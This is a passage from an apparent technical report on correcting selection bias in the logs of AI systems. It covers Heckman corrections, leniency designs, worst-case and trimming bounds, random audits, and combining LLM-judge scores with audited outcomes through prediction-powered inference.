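| Bayesian, one quality level and two response rates overall | 0.371 | 0.187 to 0.586 |
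| Bayesian, two response rates per topic, weak priors | 0.300 | 0.140 to 0.527 |
| Bayesian, two response rates per topic, informed priors | 0.548 | 0.376 to 0.720 |

Weighting by topic removes less than a third of the error, because most of the selection happens within topics. Only the version with informed priors has an interval that contains the true value, and that interval is 34 points wide. This version did only marginally better in a standard test of prediction than the version that assumes equal response rates, whose estimate was 26 points too low. Morandi and Viswanathan therefore advise against choosing a correction by its fit.

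Under the informed priors, around 7% of satisfied users rate an interaction, and dissatisfied users are around 2.5 times as likely to do so. The 7% figure is exactly the average of the 2% to 12% range used in the simulation. An operator who has that figure hardly needs the model. Thumbs-up made up 4.4% of all interactions in the simulation, and dividing 4.4% by 7% gives a quality estimate of 62%, closer to the truth than the model's 55%. An operator who assumed a 5% response rate among satisfied users would have got 87% from the same division, and one who assumed 10% would have got 44%.

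Morandi and Viswanathan also repeated the simulation with different limits on how much more likely dissatisfied users were to rate. The table shows the errors in percentage points.

| Largest factor | Average of the ratings | Weighting by topic | Informed priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

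When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to rate, the informed model did worse than the plain average, because its priors assume a difference that wasn't there. In 50 more runs with a largest factor of 10, the model's interval contained the true value every time, with a typical width of 40 points. But those runs drew response rates from the same ranges as before, so they did not test what happens when the priors are wrong.

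For a new product, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest setting the priors from dashboard data. The operator doubles the thumbs-up rate to estimate satisfied users' response rate, and divides the thumbs-down rate by the thumbs-up rate to estimate the ratio of dissatisfied users' response rate to satisfied users'. In their example, users give a thumbs-up to 5% of interactions and a thumbs-down to 10%, so the priors centre on 10% and 2. The rule assumes that about half of users are satisfied. They argue that it isn't circular because the priors are wide enough to allow for an error in that assumption.

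Yet the centres of these priors always imply a quality of 50%, whatever thumbs-up rate the dashboard shows, because the calculation divides that rate by twice itself. A wide prior lets the estimate move away from 50%, but the ratings within a topic cannot determine the direction, because every quality level fits them if the two response rates change to match.

The alternative is to use typical values from other products. Morandi and Viswanathan cite industry surveys in which negative feedback is 1.5 to 6 times as common as positive feedback. Claude's users give about one thumbs-down for every four thumbs-up, which is far below that range. The default factor of 2.5 would imply that 91% of Claude's users are satisfied, while the dashboard rule would centre the estimate at 50%. An operator needs outcomes from people who didn't rate to choose between such figures. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend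 comparing the estimate with a small set of interactions that human judges have assessed for quality.

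## Logs chosen by operators, reviewers and consent settings

Users decide whether to give a thumbs or star rating, so they determine which of those outcomes reach the data. For many other records of AI systems, a filter picks the transcripts that people read, a reviewer chooses which ones need a closer look, or a privacy setting determines what the operator may keep. What the Heckman correction can do with these records depends on the reasons for the selection and on whether the operator has a record of them.

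### Outcomes known only after a decision

A court finds out whether a defendant would miss the trial only if a judge grants release. Lakkaraju and colleagues studied bail decisions in 2017 and called the general problem *selective labels*. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that earlier human decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, financial auditing and social media moderation. The same problem arises with AI systems. An engineer finds out whether a coding agent's change breaks anything only after accepting it, and a safety team learns whether a conversation broke the rules only if someone sends it the transcript.

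Whether outcomes are missing at random (MAR) depends on the reasons behind the selection decision. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, explain this using loans, where a lender sees repayment only from the applicants it accepts. Outcomes are MAR if the lender decides only on recorded information, but missing not at random (MNAR) if staff overrule the credit score for reasons missing from the data, such as a court judgment against the applicant.

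Suppose a filter gives every transcript a score from 0 to 1, and reviewers read all those above 0.8 and no others. The operator has the score, so nothing unobserved affects recording and the outcomes are MAR. But the operator can't tell how many violations there are below 0.8. Reweighting needs some recorded cases in every group, and the low-scoring groups have none. The Heckman correction doesn't help either, because every transcript above 0.8 is certain to be recorded, so λ is zero for all of them. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) likewise argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard adjustments for sample selection often fail with selective labels, even when no unobserved information influenced the decisions.

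Kozodoi and colleagues could check corrections against actual outcomes because their lender had approved some loans at random. They found that testing a correction only on ordinary accepted applicants gives misleading results. Inferring the outcomes of rejected applicants improved the credit-scoring model only modestly. Adjusting the model's evaluation helped more, raising profit by about 8% when they used the adjusted evaluation to decide how many applicants to accept. That adjustment requires prior knowledge of how often rejected applicants would default.

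### Strict and lenient reviewers

Suppose a first reviewer skims each transcript and escalates some to a second reviewer, who scores the seriousness of any problem from 0 to 10. The first reviewer may react to something the logged features don't capture, such as a user's tone or a hint of bad intent, which would make the missing scores missing not at random (MNAR). But some first reviewers are stricter and escalate more. If the operator assigns transcripts to first reviewers at random, the first reviewer's identity can serve as an instrument, much as the interviewer's identity did in the HIV surveys.

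Economists call this a *leniency design*, and *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) is a practical guide to the method. In its main example, patent examiners of differing leniency decide on applications from start-ups, and the outcome, known for every firm, is how many patents the firm applies for later. Selective labels are harder to handle because the reviewer's decision also determines whether the outcome is known.

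Leniency designs usually assume *monotonicity*, the economists' term for the common direction of effect that the Heckman model also requires. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues explain that this is equivalent to assuming that all reviewers rank the cases in the same order and differ only in their cutoffs. Reviewers who weigh several criteria differently will not share a ranking, and neither will reviewers of unequal skill, because the less skilled make more mistakes. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a study of radiologists in which differences in skill accounted for about 40% of the variation in leniency. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, consider monotonicity particularly unlikely when the instrument is the random assignment of decision makers.

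In the Heckman model, a more skilled first reviewer has a higher error correlation, because their hunches match seriousness more closely. But the correction assumes the correlation is the same for every reviewer. In the invented example below, the average seriousness over all transcripts is 3.0, with a standard deviation of 1.5. One reviewer escalates 5% of transcripts and the other 15%. The errors are normal, and transcripts are assigned to reviewers at random.

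| Error correlation of the 5% reviewer | Error correlation of the 15% reviewer | Average recorded scores | Heckman estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 4.86 and 4.40 | 3.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 4.86 and 3.93 | 1.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 4.24 and 4.40 | 4.9 |

The estimate is almost two points too low if the less skilled reviewer escalates more, and almost two points too high if the more skilled reviewer does.

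The data can sometimes reveal such differences. Under monotonicity, two reviewers who escalate the same share of transcripts must escalate the same kinds of transcript, so their average recorded scores should match. At a 5% escalation rate, reviewers with correlations of 0.6 and 0.4 would have averages of 4.86 and 4.24. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues caution that a mismatch could also come from non-random assignment or a failure of exclusion.

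An operator can also run a more direct check by giving the same transcripts to several first reviewers. If the reviewers rank the transcripts the same way, a stricter reviewer will escalate every transcript that a more lenient one does. Patent offices don't assign two examiners to one application, but some courts have panels of judges. The guide describes research on such panels in which judges often violated monotonicity, but not badly enough to bias the leniency estimates much. This is less reassuring for the Heckman correction, which extrapolates to transcripts that no reviewer would escalate, whereas the leniency estimates concern the effect of a decision on cases about which judges disagree.

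*A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) uses a weaker assumption that allows judges with different recorded characteristics to differ in skill. An operator could likewise group reviewers by training and experience and estimate a separate error correlation for each group. Each group would need both strict and lenient reviewers.

Transcripts are rarely assigned to reviewers completely at random. The US patent office sends each application to a specialist unit, and assignment is close to random only among the examiners working in that unit at the time. AI companies may sort transcripts by language or topic, and night-shift reviewers see transcripts from users in other time zones. The operator should then compare reviewers only within the same queue and period. If a manager sends the worst-looking transcripts to the best reviewers, assignment is not independent of transcript quality,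 and comparing within queues won't fix that.

Exclusion requires that the first reviewer does not influence the score. This fails if one person both escalates and scores transcripts, since someone quick to escalate may also score harshly. It can also fail if the second reviewer reads the first one's notes. The operator can prevent both problems by assigning the two jobs to different people and hiding the first reviewer's notes from the second.

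Each reviewer also has to handle enough transcripts. Someone who escalates 5% in the long run has a 36% chance of escalating none of the first 20, so a short record is weak evidence of strictness. In leniency designs, this noise brings back some of the selection bias, because each case's own decision is included in its reviewer's measured leniency. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend an estimator that excludes each case when measuring its reviewer's leniency.

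Since a valid instrument alone doesn't determine the overall average, Rambachan and colleagues use the assignment of reviewers to derive a range of possible values. They note that Lakkaraju and colleagues reported a single point within such a range, and that other researchers extrapolated across decision makers, as in identification at infinity. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also gives only partial answers when the decision maker saw more than the records contain. To get a single answer, it assumes MAR and that every kind of case has some chance of being recorded.

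### Consent settings and deletion

A privacy setting can remove information needed for step one. When a user declines to share conversations, the operator may still know the account's country, subscription plan and number of conversations, but not what the conversations were about. The operator can then fit the probit with account features only. The outcome equation is also limited to these features, because estimating the overall average requires x for every conversation, including the unrecorded ones.

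If the operator doesn't keep even the counts, the sample is truncated and step one is impossible. University libraries have this problem with electronic books. Veenstra and Muñoz-Arias (2026), in *Retrievable but Unencountered*, report that a book nobody opened can be missing from the standard usage reports instead of appearing with a zero. An AI operator could avoid this by saving the table of response rates described earlier, where its privacy terms allow.

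The default setting could be a strong instrument. Suppose that, where the law permits both defaults, an operator randomly assigns new accounts to a default of sharing or not sharing. If 80% of users share under the first default and 15% under the second, and reviewers score the answers in a sample of the shared conversations, the values of λ are 0.35 and 1.55. The correction therefore multiplies the gap between the two arms' average scores by only 1.3.

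However, the default mostly affects people who never open the settings page. The 20% who decline even when sharing is the default have made a deliberate choice, perhaps because they discuss their health or their clients' affairs. As with the Norwegian prize, the instrument provides evidence about nonparticipants whose choice it can change and almost none about the rest. Because these users are only 20% of the total, an error of a full point in the model's estimate for them changes the overall average by only 0.2. The exclusion assumption is also doubtful, since users who know that the company keeps their conversations may ask different questions.

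If a company changes the default for everyone on one date, comparing the periods before and after is no better than the comparisons across interface changes discussed earlier. A change that applies only to new accounts is more useful, because the company can compare accounts opened just before it with those opened just after. The comparison fails if publicity about the change affects who signs up, or if the company releases a new model in the same week.

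A retention rule is less promising. Suppose the operator keeps a random half of conversations, with any ratings, for 30 days and the other half for 90. At the end of a quarter, about three times as many ratings survive in the second group. The rule is random and doesn't change anyone's opinion, but it triples the chance that a rating is still on record for both satisfied and dissatisfied users. The resulting data therefore provide no information about selection, as with the earlier request to rate that tripled both response rates.

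Deleting logs by age alone is otherwise harmless once the operator accounts for the date. Deletion by users is a bigger problem because they may remove conversations that embarrassed them.

### Clicks on items that the system showed

Search engines and recommendation systems record clicks only on the items they display. Veenstra and Muñoz-Arias list four possible reasons why a library's records show no use of a book: the system never displayed it, readers overlooked it, they saw it and chose something else, or they used it through a channel the library doesn't measure. Only the third reveals a preference. The same ambiguity affects the logs of an assistant that suggests replies and records which ones people accept.

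Ovaisi, Ahsan and colleagues (2020), in *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems*, applied the Heckman correction to click data from ranked results. The usual remedy for bias in such data was to give more weight to clicks on low-ranked results, which people are less likely to notice. But weighting cannot correct for the missing clicks on documents below the display cut-off, which nobody could click. Their method first uses a probit to predict which documents the system displays, then predicts clicks from each document's features and λ, the correction term from the first step. The first step needs data on the documents that the system did not display, which most ranking systems discard before training.

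Ovaisi and colleagues tested the Heckman method on search data from Yahoo in which experts had judged each document's relevance. They trained a simple ranker on 1% of the data, used it to rank the rest, and simulated clicks on the documents above a cut-off. On the smaller of two datasets, with 1,266 queries, the Heckman method did better than weighting when users were only slightly less likely to click lower results, and worse when they were much less likely to. In between, the better method depended on the measure of quality. On the larger dataset, with 19,944 training queries, the Heckman method did better however steeply clicks fell off in the simulations. It was also more robust to clicks on irrelevant documents.

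These results are weak evidence that the method corrects for selection on unobservables. The simulated ranker chose documents by their features, and the analysts had those features, so the clicks were missing at random (MAR). Both equations also used the same features, so the method had no instrument. The gains may have come from λ compensating for a click equation that was too simple. Ovaisi and colleagues also kept the λ term when they computed the final rankings, but an estimate for all documents, displayed or not, should leave it out.

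Later work on the same problem includes *Unbiased Top-k Learning to Rank with Causal Likelihood Decomposition* (2022). The task is easier when a system sometimes displays items at random. Howe names such exploration as a natural instrument in machine learning, along with the site, annotator or batch that a data point came from. If the operator also logs each item's probability of being displayed, and none of these probabilities is zero, it can use them to weight the clicks and doesn't need the Heckman correction for this step.

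### Letting software choose the instrument

Machine-learning datasets often have dozens of features and no obvious instrument. Mai and Wu (2023), in *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model*, automate the choice of instruments with a method called Heckman-FA. It puts every feature in the selection equation and learns which to put in the outcome equation as well. The features it leaves out of the outcome equation serve as instruments.

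The method first learns a probability of including each feature by minimising prediction error on recorded cases. It then draws 1,000 candidate feature sets from those probabilities. It keeps the sets whose estimated error correlation falls within a range chosen by the user, and from these picks the one that best fits the recorded outcomes, with a penalty for extra features.

Mai and Wu tested it on two datasets in which they had hidden some outcomes. For crime rates in US communities, the mean squared error on test data fell about 7%, from 0.0218 without correction to 0.0203. For the risk scores of Florida defendants in the COMPAS dataset, it fell about 2.5%, from 0.2568 to 0.2504.

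Better predictions do not make the instruments valid. Going by the order of the paper's feature list, the instruments for the Florida data were the number of juvenile misdemeanours, reoffending within two years, being over 45 and race. Juvenile misdemeanours very likely have a direct link to a criminal risk score. A second version of the method moved reoffending into the outcome equation and used sex as an instrument instead, and its test error was slightly lower still, at 0.2495. The two versions rest on contradictory assumptions about what affects the score, yet they predict about equally well.

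Because λ depends on every feature in the selection equation, it can take over part of a feature's effect if the software wrongly drops that feature from the outcome equation, with little loss of fit. The permitted range for the error correlation doesn't test the instrument either. Mai and Wu set it at 0.3 to 0.5 for the Florida data and 0.01 to 0.1 for the crime data, so the method could only estimate positive selection in both.

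Mai, Du and colleagues (2023) present a related method for yes/no outcomes, BiasCorr, in *A Robust Classifier under Missing-Not-At-Random Sample Selection Bias*. They list the features for each equation by hand rather than searching for instruments. BiasCorr extends an existing likelihood method by the econometrician William Greene, adding guesses for the missing labels and an estimated chance of selection for the unlabelled cases. The table shows its accuracy on test data, with ranges covering four versions of the method.

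| Dataset | No correction | Greene's method | BiasCorr | Trained on all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (type of employer) | 62.4% | 62.9% | 69.8–85.8% | 86.6% |
| German (credit risk) | 69.3% | 69.7% | 71.0–71.6% | 72.7% |
| Drug (use of sedatives) | 66.8% | 66.7% | 67.4–69.2% | 69.1% |

When Mai and colleagues used a neural network instead of logistic regression to guess the missing labels in the Adult data, accuracy rose from about 70% to 86%. Both models learn only from recorded cases, so the gain reflects better guesses rather than a better account of selection. The hiding rules were also simpler than the paper's title suggests. In the Adult data, for example, a label was visible only for people with more than 12 years of education. Because years of education is one of the listed features, the labels were missing at random (MAR) given those features, although there were no recorded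 cases at lower levels of education. The tests do not show how the method would perform if selection depended on something nobody had logged.

### Tasks that developers kept out of an experiment

Selection can also distort a randomised experiment if participants choose which tasks to enter. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) described such a case in February. In early 2025 it had found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers take 19% longer on tasks. In August 2025 it began a second study with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers described each task before METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for it.

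For developers who had also taken part in the first study, AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% (95% confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase). For new recruits, the estimated cut was 4% (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the benefit. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

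Randomisation still makes the comparison fair for the tasks that developers submitted, but those tasks are not typical. The developers selected on the effect of AI, which is what METR wanted to measure. The first step of a Heckman correction would need a record of the withheld tasks, and METR mentions none in its account. Since the projects are open source, their public lists of open issues might reveal some of the withheld tasks.

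The correction would also need an instrument. METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour between the studies, and thinks this probably contributed to the selection. The cut is a poor instrument because the AI tools and most of the developers changed too. Randomly varying the pay within one study would be better. Pay might affect how fast people work, but if it did so by the same percentage with and without AI, the estimated percentage effect of AI would not change.

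Other tasks dropped out after randomisation. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR still has a record of these tasks because the developers had submitted them. But the assignment to work with or without AI cannot be the instrument, since it affects the time taken as well as the chance of finishing. If developers abandoned the slowest tasks in the group without AI, the average time in that group is too short and the benefit of AI looks too small.

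*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) assumes effects for the missing tasks and developers and arrives at a speedup of 20%. Its author deliberately chose values on the high side and does not offer the result as a best guess.

METR is considering changes to its study design that would give developers fewer choices. It could assign fixed tasks so that developers don't select their own, or run shorter, better-paid experiments to increase compliance. It could also assign each developer to work either with or without AI on all tasks. That would reduce the incentive to withhold particular tasks, but METR expects it to worsen selection bias among developers.

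## Bounds, sensitivity analysis and random audits

An analyst who cannot check a correction's assumptions can report a range of possible averages instead of a single estimate. The analyst can also obtain outcomes for a random sample of interactions, including ones that would otherwise have none.

### Worst-case bounds

If p is the response rate, the average over all interactions is

μ = p × E(Y | R = 1) + (1 − p) × E(Y | R = 0)

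The operator can estimate everything on the right except the last average, and on a ten-point scale that average must lie between 1 and 10. In the request arm of the running example, 15% of users give an average rating of 5.2, so

lowest μ = 0.15 × 5.2 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.63

highest μ = 0.15 × 5.2 + 0.85 × 10 = 9.28

Statisticians have used such *worst-case bounds* since the 1950s, and Charles Manski popularised them in economics. Horowitz and Manski (1995) point out that bounds avoid the untestable assumptions about missing outcomes that a single answer usually requires. In *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) explain that these bounds are sharp, meaning that no narrower range is valid without further assumptions.

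The arm without a request gives a range of 1.20 to 9.75, which contains the first range, so combining the arms does not narrow the first range. This always happens if the request changes no ratings and deters nobody, because everyone who rates without the request would then also rate with it, and the request arm only adds known ratings.

More traffic makes the two endpoints more precise but doesn't bring them closer together. On a scale from 1 to M, the distance between them is (M − 1)(1 − p), where p is the share of users who rate. On the ten-point scale, 89% of users would have to rate to narrow the range to one point. If 1% of users click a thumb and 80% of the clicks are positive, the satisfied share could be anything from 0.8% to 99.8%. Even in the Norwegian survey, where about half of those invited responded, the bounds for employment were 49 percentage points apart.

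An analyst can narrow the range by assuming a direction of selection. In the running example, the extra users who rate because of the request average 5.3, and those who rate anyway average 5.0. If average ratings never fall as reluctance to rate rises, the 85% who rate in neither arm average at least 5.3, and the range becomes 5.29 to 9.28. The recorded ratings cannot confirm this assumption for the 85%. In the Norwegian survey, the same assumption produced a range for earnings that lay entirely above the true value.

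### Bounds on the effect of a new version

An operator comparing two versions of its assistant has a related problem, because a new version may change which users leave ratings as well as how satisfied users are. Lee (2009, *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*) developed bounds for such cases while studying a randomised trial of Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people. The programme affected who had a job, and the data include wages only for people with jobs. Lee had no credible instrument, because variables that predicted employment, such as education and criminal history, could also affect wages.

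Suppose an operator randomly assigns users to the old or new version. With the old version, 4% of users leave a rating and the average is 5.0. With the new one, 5% do and the average is 5.4. If the new version deters nobody from rating, a fifth of its raters would not have rated the old one. The analyst doesn't know which fifth, so Lee's method bounds the new version's average rating among the other raters. Removing the lowest fifth of the new version's ratings gives the highest possible average, and removing the highest fifth gives the lowest.

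If the ratings are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 2.5, trimming moves the average by about 0.9 points in either direction. The effect of the new version is then between about −0.5 and 1.3 points. If the response rates were 4.9% and 5%, the analyst would trim only 2% of the ratings, and the range would be 0.3 to 0.5.

Trimming can give much narrower bounds than the worst-case approach. Four years after the Job Corps trial began, the worst-case bounds on the programme's effect on log wages were −0.75 and 0.80, so the programme could have roughly halved wages or more than doubled them. With trimming, Lee could reject effects below −3.7% and above 11.2%.

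However, these bounds apply only to people who would rate both versions, about 4% of users in this example, and not to the average over all users. They also assume that the version affects whether people rate in the same direction for everyone, which Lee calls fundamentally untestable with such data. This is doubtful for ratings, because a better version may give some users less reason to complain and others more reason to praise it. If those two groups are the same size, the response rate doesn't change, so the method trims nothing and gives a single estimate even though the two versions have different sets of raters.

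### Choosing values for the error correlation

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst keeps the Heckman model but fixes the error correlation ρ at several values instead of estimating it, and reports the result for each. *On identification and estimation of Heckman models* (Cook, Lee and Newberger, 2021) provides Stata commands for this, including versions for yes/no outcomes.

Take an operator with no instrument, a response rate of 5% and an average recorded rating of 5.0. To keep the numbers round, let σ be 2 instead of the running example's 2.5. The corrected average is

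μ = 5.0 − ρσλ = 5.0 − ρ × 2 × 2.063

This gives 5.0 if ρ is zero, about 5.8 if it is −0.2 and about 7.1 if it is −0.5. The table shows how these results change with the response rate, with the recorded average held at 5.0.

| Response rate | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9 | 5.0 | 6.1 | 7.7 |
| 5% | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| 15% | 4.4 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.8 |

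Cook and colleagues warn against using their commands to search for the best-fitting ρ when there is no valid instrument. One of their examples shows that estimates of ρ can be unstable even with instruments. It uses the dataset of 753 married women mentioned earlier, with family income and number of children as the instruments. The best-fitting ρ was 0.99 when the outcome was the wage in dollars, but Stata's estimate was −0.80 when the outcome was the logarithm of the wage. Switching from dollars to logarithms reversed the estimated direction of selection, and the errors cannot be normal in both versions.

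The range of values for ρ needs justification. For a regression of women's log wages without an instrument, Cook and colleagues consider only positive values, because ability should raise both a woman's pay and her chance of working. Over that range, the estimated effect of a year of education goes from 0.107 to 0.184. For ratings, even the sign of ρ is uncertain, since negative feedback far outnumbers positive feedback in some products and the reverse is true in others.

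A feature logged for every conversation, such as length, can suggest how large the error correlation might be. Suppose rated conversations are 0.4 standard deviations longer than average. At a 5% response rate, an error correlation of 0.4/2.063, or about 0.19, would produce that gap. Joseph Altonji and colleagues proposed a related method in 2005 that uses the correlation in observed characteristics to limit the plausible correlation in unobserved ones. But users have more reason to rate a conversation because they are satisfied or dissatisfied than because it was long, so the correlation for satisfaction could well be larger.

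The operator can also estimate ρ by comparing early raters with those who answer only after a reminder, as Harris and colleagues do. This comparison is a weak basis for choosing a range for ρ, because in the Norwegian survey the reminder and the incentive gave estimates with opposite signs for the same outcome.

An operator that can't defend any range for ρ can still report the value at which its decision would change. Suppose it will keep a model in service only if the average rating over all users is above 6. In the 5% example, that requires ρ to be below −0.24. Colleagues who disagree about ρ can then see whether their values lead to different decisions.

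### Random audits

With a random audit, the operator doesn't have to guess ρ. The operator draws interactions at random and obtains the outcome for each one, whether or not it would otherwise have been recorded. If the outcomes have a standard deviation of 2, auditing 400 interactions gives a standard error of 2/√400 = 0.1, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.2 points either way. This calculation requires no instrument and no assumption about the shape of m(u), and the width of the interval is practically the same whether the sample is drawn from 40,000 interactions or 40 million.

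Survey statisticians use a version that keeps the existing answers. In 1946 Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed surveying people by post and then interviewing a random sample of those who had not replied. This is called double sampling or two-phase sampling. The estimate is

μ = p × (average recorded outcome) + (1 − p) × (average outcome in the follow-up sample)

At a 5% response rate, a follow-up sample is hardly more precise than an ordinary audit of the same size. At 50%, a follow-up sample of 400 gives a standard error of about 0.05 if there are many recorded ratings. An ordinary audit would need 1,600 interactions to match that.

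The follow-up must measure the same outcome as the original ratings. Coppock, Gerber and colleagues (2017), in *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes*, call this *outcome stability* and note that payments, a different way of asking or a long delay can violate it. Stability is easier to ensure for reviewers' verdicts, because the operator can send any transcript it has kept to the same reviewers. For user ratings, the operator has to go back to the users, who may have forgotten the conversation or since discovered that the answer was wrong.

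Rare outcomes require a larger or better-targeted audit. If one conversation in 1,000 breaks the rules, an audit of 400 has a 67% chance of finding no violations. Suppose the earlier filter, which sends reviewers only the transcripts that score above 0.8, selects 1% of all transcripts, and a fifth of these contain violations. That is 0.2% of all transcripts. The operator then audits 2,000 random transcripts from the remaining 99% and finds two violations. This suggests that the filter misses violations in about 0.1% of all transcripts, or a third of all violations. With only two cases, however, the 95% confidence interval for the missed violations runs from about 0.01% to 0.36% of all transcripts.

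The operator can improve on this by auditing more of the transcripts that score just below 0.8, as long as it knows each transcript's selection probability and weights the results accordingly. *Active inference* uses a model's predictions to choose these probabilities. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that estimating the best selection probabilities from the same data creates dependencies that complicate the standard errors.

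An audit can also test a fitted correction. In the running example, the Heckman estimate is 5.81 with a standard error of 0.25. The standard deviation is 2.5, so the average from an audit of 400 conversations has a standard error of 0.125, and the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of 0.28. If the audit found an average of 6.90, as expected when m(u) is linear in u, the gap would be almost four standard errors and the operator could reject the Heckman correction. An average of 5.53, as expected under the t shape with 3 degrees of freedom, would be one standard error away, too close to reject the correction. A larger audit would help little, because most of the uncertainty comes from the Heckman estimate.

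The audit's own estimate is more precise than the corrected one, so the correction has little use for the period the audit covers, but it may be useful afterwards. If the average rating is 5.8 in the audit and 5.0 in the recorded data, the response rate is 5% and σ is 2, then ρ is about −0.19. The operator can use this value in later months, assuming that users' rating habits haven't changed.

### When people refuse the audit

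Hansen and Hurwitz assumed that everyone in the follow-up sample would answer. If some refuse, their outcomes stay missing, and their refusal may again depend on those outcomes. Coppock and colleagues therefore combine double sampling with worst-case bounds.

Suppose that 5% of users give a rating without being asked, with an average of 5.0. The operator contacts a random sample of the others, and 60% of them answer, with an average of 5.8. The remaining 40% could have any average from 1 to 10, so the average over all users lies between 3.94 and 7.36. This range is still wide, but much narrower than the 1.20 to 9.75 that the original ratings alone would give.

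Coppock and colleagues also offer a compromise, in which the analyst assumes that only a fraction δ of those who refuse have the most extreme outcomes and the rest resemble the people who answered. If δ is 0.2, the range in this example is 5.40 to 6.08. The data cannot determine δ or ρ, but an analyst can report how large δ would have to be to change a conclusion.

The width of the bounds depends on the share of people who don't answer, not on the size of the audit. If 95% of the follow-up sample answered, the bounds would be only 0.43 points wide. An operator with a fixed budget may do better by contacting 400 users repeatedly, and paying them if necessary, than by sending 4,000 users one message that most of them ignore. A higher response rate always narrows the worst-case bounds, although Dutz and colleagues found that it can make the plain average worse.

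### Whether model judges can fill the gaps

A language model judge can score every transcript, including those of users who never rate. Operators could use these scores in place of the missing outcomes if the judge noticed the same problems as users. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) found in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that such judges often miss problems that users notice.

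The researchers had Google's Gemini 3 Flash insert errors into answers to 500 difficult questions, for example by reversing a condition or removing an essential detail. Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then each tried to improve the faulty answers, once with feedback on how to fix the error and once without. The researchers selected the cases in which only the revision with feedback fixed the error, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better. They repeated the experiment with feedback that real users had given in conversations. The table shows how often Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the revision that had fixed the problem.

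| Model that revised the answers | Inserted errors | Problems raised by real users |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (smaller) | 80.9% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (larger) | 54.6% | 34% |

The judge could also declare a tie, so 50% is not the chance level. The results for real users are less certain because a model decided whether each revision had fixed the problem, and its decisions agreed poorly with human annotation for real feedback (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for inserted errors).

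A judge preferred the original answer to the faulty one in at least 96.6% of cases when the two were nearly identical apart from the error. Problems arose when the revisions also differed in other ways. Revisions made without feedback contained more style changes, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the judge was biased towards such changes.

They also found that models tend to misjudge errors they cannot fix themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash was the judge, it chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it could fix the error without help, but in only 72.2% of cases where it had needed feedback. A judge about as capable as the assistant is therefore likely to miss some of the same errors. If this carries over from comparing two answers to scoring one, the judge will give high scores to some answers that leave users dissatisfied.

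### Combining judge scores with an audit

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the audit to measure the judge's average error and then subtracts it:

estimate = (judge's average over all interactions) − (average of judge's score minus true outcome in the audit)

Suppose a judge gives 100,000 conversations an average score of 7.0, but its scores in 400 audited conversations average 1.2 points above the users' ratings. Subtracting that gap gives an estimate of 5.8. Even a badly biased judge need not bias the estimate, because the audit measures the bias and the subtraction removes it.

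A poor judge can still make the estimate less precise than the audit alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance for yes/no outcomes. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied, and the judge disagrees with users in 25% of conversations and underestimates satisfaction by 10 percentage points overall. With 400 audited conversations and unlimited judge scores, PPI has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the audit alone. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise finds that a different way of correcting the judge improves on human labels alone only if the judge is accurate enough.

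A later version, PPI++, gives less weight to the judge when its scores predict the outcome poorly. The gain in precision is modest for judges like those Chen and colleagues tested, whose scores had average rank correlations of 0.29 to 0.39 with human ratings of customer-service dialogues. If the ordinary correlations are similar, an audit of 400 with such a judge is about as precise as an audit of 440 to 470 without one.

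*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the method to evaluating search results, where people label single documents but the quality measure applies to a whole query. The paper tests this version on a public benchmark and in a live product experiment.

Standard PPI requires the labelled cases to be a random sample (*A Unified Framework for Inference with General Missingness Patterns*, 2025), so an operator can't use voluntary ratings in place of an audit. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) used house prices to test what happens when labelling depends on the outcome. Houses above a certain price were 2, 5 or 10 times as likely as the others to have a label. Neither the classical method nor any of the five versions of PPI remained valid.

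### Combining judge scores with voluntary ratings

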